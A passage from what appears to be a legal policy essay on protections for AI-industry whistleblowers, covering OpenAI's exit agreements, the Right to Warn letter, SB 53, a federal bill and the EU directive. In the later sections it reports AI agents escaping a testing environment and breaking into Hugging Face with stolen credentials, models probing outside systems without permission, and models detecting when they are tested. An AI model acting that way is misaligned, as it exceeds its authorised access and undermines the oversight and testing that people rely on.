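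Bloch-Wehba also points out that not everyone can bear the consequences of speaking out. Research suggests that women are more likely than men to report wrongdoing and more likely to suffer retaliation for it. Retaliation is common in any case. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, cites a study that found employers had retaliated in the vast majority of lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Katyal's argument doesn't solve this problem, since the immunity she relies on provides neither an income nor a lawyer. Haugen had a nonprofit to pay the bills, but most engineers won't have that support.

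Another problem is that Congress tends to react to whatever scandal reaches it. Political scientists distinguish "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders alert legislators to a problem, from "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators regularly inspect a sample of conduct. Bloch-Wehba worries that leaks about content moderation could draw attention away from measures such as a comprehensive privacy law. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) raised a related concern that lawmakers were empowering whistleblowers rather than regulating AI.

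Katyal anticipated some of this. She wrote that the immunity should add to broad regulatory transparency rather than replace it, and her human impact statements would require companies to examine their systems routinely, before anyone complains. These examinations are a kind of patrol, though companies would conduct them themselves. She also saw the immunity's case-by-case operation as an advantage, while Bloch-Wehba sees it as much of the problem.

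Katyal and Bloch-Wehba differ most over publicity. The hearings and press coverage that Bloch-Wehba describes often depend on the public finding out. Under Katyal's procedure, a lawyer and an official might investigate a biased model without anyone else hearing of it. That may be enough to fix one hiring system, but it is less likely to persuade Congress to pass a law.

Bloch-Wehba recommends adding whistleblower protections to the FTC Act and to any new law on technology transparency, which would have helped someone in Jones's position. She also suggests that expert agencies set up hotlines for reports of ethical as well as legal violations. The immunity in Katyal's proposal requires at least a suspected violation of law, which became a serious obstacle when AI lab employees began to speak out.

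### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and resigned in April 2024. He had come to doubt that the company would act responsibly in trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that bars workers from criticising the company. His refusal put at risk shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that value the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

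Kokotajlo had already earned the shares, which were vested equity. OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested shares. The company had apparently used such terms since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. Because signatories could not mention the agreement, outsiders learned about it only after someone had refused to sign.

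Kokotajlo described the refusal in an online comment on 11 May, and the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox six days later. AIWI reports that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a post not to cancel anyone's vested equity and said he hadn't known about the provisions. Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees from it. Anthropic, a rival AI company, removed similar terms from its agreements.

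The DTSA immunity had almost no bearing on this. A former employee can call a company reckless without revealing a trade secret, so a defence against trade secret claims does not protect someone who has promised not to criticise the company. The immunity also does not stop a company from taking back shares. OpenAI retreated because of publicity, but it remained free to propose such terms again. Kokotajlo also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement signed on joining the company.

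### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Their premise was close to Katyal's. They argued that AI companies knew much about the dangers of their systems that governments and the public did not, and that without effective oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

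The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not impose or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected.
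4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

On the last point, the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if there was one. Until one existed, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

Trade secrets were not the AI lab whistleblowers' main complaint. William Saunders signed the letter after leaving OpenAI. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he separated information that would help a competitor copy a system from the much larger category of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Graves and Katyal made nearly the same distinction, but they were arguing about what trade secret law should cover, and a contract can make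 information confidential whether or not it is a trade secret.

The harms were also different. Katyal wanted to expose discrimination, which is often illegal even when hard to prove. The signatories feared outcomes ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over AI systems, possibly ending in human extinction. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of these risks were not yet regulated. Ben Gantt, writing for the labour law site OnLabor, likewise notes that existing protections generally cover only reports of legal violations. An employee who sees a company skip a safety test may have nothing illegal to report, and so may also fall outside the DTSA immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law.

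This also makes confidential reporting less useful. Officials can enforce the law against discrimination when they receive evidence of it, but they may have no power to act against a practice that is dangerous but legal, which is a good reason to want to tell the public. There is still a case for secrecy, because details of a model's weaknesses could help someone misuse it. The signatories allowed for this by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, but they didn't say who would decide what was necessary.

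All four requests were for voluntary commitments, so they belong to what Katyal calls private accountability. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. In October it published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation. AIWI cautions that this promise may not be legally binding, and an employee would have to report something to find out whether OpenAI would keep it.

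### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a complaint with the SEC, alleging that the company's nondisclosure agreements illegally kept employees from warning regulators. The complaint relied on much the same rule that Tye had used for Haugen, which bars employers from stopping people from communicating with the SEC. The rule applies to privately held companies, such as OpenAI, as well as listed ones.

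After the complaint, five senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would remove any provisions that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In a separate letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the company appeared to be putting commercial success ahead of transparency and safety. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

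Securities law was again the most useful tool available, but it only partly suited the problem. Even if the SEC had upheld every allegation, OpenAI's employees would have been freer to report possible securities violations to the agency but would still have had no general right to tell the public that a model was dangerous.

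## 2025 and 2026: AI whistleblower laws and the OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's employment law matters a great deal to their staff. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected breach of any federal, state or local law. The employee may report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the law was broken. The section applies even if making such reports is part of the employee's job. Its ban on retaliation protects employees from dismissal, which the DTSA immunity does not do.

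It does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, which was the Right to Warn signatories' complaint. It also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, which is a problem for Katyal's proposal. An engineer who gives source code to an agency might be immune from a trade secret lawsuit under federal law, while the employer argues that state law still allows it to dismiss the engineer.

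### Laws written for AI

With SB 53, California tried to cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic risk", whether or not anyone has broken the law, as well as breaches of SB 53 itself. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

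A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of several listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

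The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill wanted. An engineer who discovers a danger while training models may not be protected, although Katyal valued insiders because they come across such dangers in their ordinary work.

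The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) is broader. Senator Charles Grassley, who had co-sponsored the DTSA immunity, introduced it in May 2025. It would cover reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI. Employees could also report that a company had not dealt properly with a serious, specific threat from AI to national security or to people's health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 casualties. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged legislators to expand it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

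The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Member states carry out the directive through their own legislation, so the details vary.

| Law | Who is protected | What harms count | Who may receive the report | What remedy follows |
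|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected breaches of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | Damages, legal fees, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
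| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that expose AI to theft | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, public authorities, and in limited cases the public | Set by national law; the employer must justify its action |

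### The engineer's choices

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who reported that its hiring model selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men. In California, section 1102.5 is the most useful of these laws. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's, which gives the engineer a reasonable basis for suspecting a breach of Title VII or the state's own discrimination law. Because of the trade secret exception, the engineer would do better to report the two selection rates without the source code, at least at first. Graves and Katyal's argument that such figures may not be trade secrets would help the engineer here.

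SB 53 would almost certainly not help, and it leaves out nearly all of the discrimination that concerned Katyal. Few companies that make hiring software are frontier developers. Even if a frontier developer made the software, a model that unfairly rejected 100,000 women would not have killed or injured any of them, and lost wages are not property damage. The same is true of biased credit scores or job advertisements that women never see. A medical algorithm that wrongly denied care could injure more than 50 people, but probably not in any of the ways SB 53 lists.

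The federal bill, which protects reports of "any violation of Federal law", would cover much of it. The engineer could report a suspected breach of Title VII without showing that the model endangered anyone. The bill is unusual in also serving AI lab employees, whose fears fit its other main category, danger to public safety, health or national security, better than a hiring model does.

The answer is more complicated under European law because the directive's list does not include the EU's employment equality laws. Unless national law goes further, the engineer would have to present the bias as a breach of some other law, much as Frances Haugen had to rely on securities law. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires its makers to examine their data for bias, but those duties had not yet begun to apply in December 2026. Data protection law is on the list, and it restricts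 fully automated decisions about people.

Once a report qualifies, the directive solves problems that Katyal found in the American immunity. The report is lawful even if it contains trade secrets, and the whistleblower is not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. Public disclosure can qualify too, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or when the public is in imminent danger. Unlike the DTSA or the European trade secrets directive that Katyal discussed, the whistleblower directive forbids firing whistleblowers for reporting.

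Newer proposals in Congress could reduce American employees' whistleblower protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If the final wording overrode SB 53's employment provisions, the lab employees they protect would need equivalent provisions in the federal law. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it is a general employment law.

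### Reporting to an agency that has stopped looking

Katyal's procedure depends on an official who receives the algorithm and wants to investigate it. The federal government largely abandoned that role for disparate impact in 2025. In April, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency in the hiring example, told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact.

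The executive order did not change Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and workers can still sue after the commission closes their file. The DTSA immunity also remains, since it depends on why and to whom the engineer disclosed the secret, not on what the recipient does next. But an engineer achieves very little by taking a serious personal risk to give evidence to an agency that will close the file. The rejected applicants can't easily take over the case because they usually don't know about the bias.

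State officials are now better recipients for whistleblowers' disclosures than federal ones. The DTSA's immunity covers disclosures to both, and California has its own civil rights agency and law against disparate impact. Katyal's proposal therefore still works in some places, depending on where the engineer or the rejected applicants live. She presented the immunity as a remedy for legislators' reluctance to regulate, but it also depends on regulators' willingness to act.

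### From Katyal's article to the 2026 guide

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative's July 2026 guide to legislation, directly links Katyal's article to current proposals. It cites her for the claim that whistleblower protections uncover 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. This is the weakest statistic in her article, and the ACFE survey behind it did not measure the effect of legal protection. The guide has better support for another premise it shares with her article, that employees know far more about AI systems than regulators do.

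The guide's recommendations address much of what Katyal left open. They would protect reports of any danger to public health and safety, not only those with causes listed in SB 53, and would restate protection for reports of illegal conduct. They would cover contractors, former employees and the outside organisations that evaluate models. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent a protected disclosure, and whistleblowers would have immunity from civil and criminal liability. This immunity comes closest to Katyal's own proposal, but the guide adds it to protection against retaliation.

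Ganz and Koch also consider why an AI researcher might stay silent. Median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is equity, so compensating a whistleblower for lost salary alone would leave out much of the loss. Many employees also depend on their employer for a visa and might have to leave the country before their case is heard. The guide therefore proposes including equity in the remedy and giving whistleblowers temporary permission to stay.

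Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the guide's proposal, the whistleblower would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the whistleblower anyway. Retaliation would also be presumed if the employer acted within 90 days of the report. California already uses versions of both rules under section 1102.5.

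In their guide, Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosures, even of grave dangers, because they consider such protection unprecedented in the United States. This is slightly overstated, since federal law protects some government employees who go to the press, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). But American law offers little precedent for protecting private-sector employees who do so, and the guide's position is close to Katyal's preference for confidential recipients.

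Bloch-Wehba and others object that whistleblowers cannot stand in for regulation. The guide partly supports this objection, stating that an agency with the power to act is as important as the protections and calling for that agency to have technical experts. This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in SB 53. An employee may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule, but the attorney general can penalise a company only for breaking one. Although the report might prompt a warning or a new law, it can't by itself stop the company from taking the risk.

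### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed.

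Coxon does not appear to have disclosed any confidential information. The published excerpts from his posts contain no internal documents, technical methods or unreported incidents. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared pressure would lead it to cut corners later. His most specific remark was that models detect when people are testing them, which he called "a daily fact" of the work. This general observation about model behaviour would be of little use to a competitor.

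Trade secret immunity was therefore irrelevant to him, and so were most of the laws in the table, since he had resigned and was not alleging a breach of the law. He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of the New York City Council then invited him to testify as the council considered AI legislation.

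Coxon's case complicates Katyal's account of what insiders contribute. She valued employees for the facts they could reveal, and he revealed almost none. People listened because he had worked at both companies and had given up money, which made his opinion more credible. But opinions are hard to check, and an official who wanted to investigate Anthropic after reading his posts would have had no document or dataset to start with.

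### The OpenAI dismissals

Three weeks later, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell people outside the company. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident. METR worked with another safety organisation, Redwood Research, and published a detailed report in late August.

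On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, violating company policy.

The three published a letter on 8 October disputing this, and each described what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that the company told him orally, but never in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni the reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According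 to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals and the way the company discussed them had left colleagues afraid to speak.

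OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued access for outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

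The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not identified the information or the policies involved, perhaps because doing so would reveal more of what it wants to protect. The researchers can't show from outside the company that the stated reasons were a pretext. Someone may have broken a rule, and the company may have enforced it more harshly because of who that person was.

The law is clearer on who may receive a trade secret. METR is neither a lawyer nor a government official, so an employee who gave it a trade secret without permission would appear to have no DTSA immunity, even if METR promised confidentiality and was investigating a serious incident. The employee might argue that METR would pass the information to an official, but would also have to show that the sole purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. General safety research would not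 meet that test. If OpenAI had authorised the disclosure, the employee would not need immunity, so whether Korbak and Balesni needed it depends on what they had permission to share. In any case, the immunity would not have prevented their dismissal.

The American laws in the table also do not list an outside evaluator as a recipient of reports. The researchers might be able to rely on SB 53 if they had earlier warned a manager about a catastrophic risk, but they would have to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. Even Ganz and Koch's guide, which would protect METR's own staff as whistleblowers, does not name METR as a body that may receive reports. However, it would protect employees who assist lawful investigations or raise concerns as part of their normal duties, which would help Korbak if what he told METR counted as either.

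Katyal partly anticipated this problem in 2019, when she tentatively suggested extending immunity to experts who examine a secret algorithm, because a lawyer or official would need technical help. At OpenAI, the company itself had invited the experts in, but it was unclear how freely its employees could talk to them. California has since begun to give evaluators an official role. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. Certification alone would probably not make an evaluator a government official under the DTSA, so Congress would still need to add evaluators to the act's list of permitted recipients.

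### The White House Accord

The dismissals became public two days after President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, bring in outside auditors, and let an independent committee examine the auditors' findings. This is close to what Katyal called private accountability, on a much larger scale than the codes of conduct she discussed. Lau and colleagues list no commitment to protect employees who report problems.

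Katyal, following Lobel, claimed that companies that police themselves need insiders who are protected when they report problems. The New York Times published one piece of evidence for this on the day of the signing, reporting that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem and told the right people. More auditors might not have helped unless those employees could safely repeat the warning to them.

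But there is also evidence that companies will disclose problems themselves. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI revealed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. None of this required an employee to invoke a whistleblower law. The companies were under intense public scrutiny at the time, partly because of Coxon, so it is hard to know whether they would disclose as much under less scrutiny.

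The accord's auditors will depend heavily on what employees tell them. An auditor can request logs and test results, but often needs someone inside the company to explain which ones matter, as the engineer in the hiring example could for the selection rates. If employees come to believe they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, whether or not that is why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. A commitment not to punish staff for answering an auditor's questions honestly would place little burden on the companies and would make the audits more credible.

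At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). More than two years after the Right to Warn letter, Congress had still not written those protections into law.
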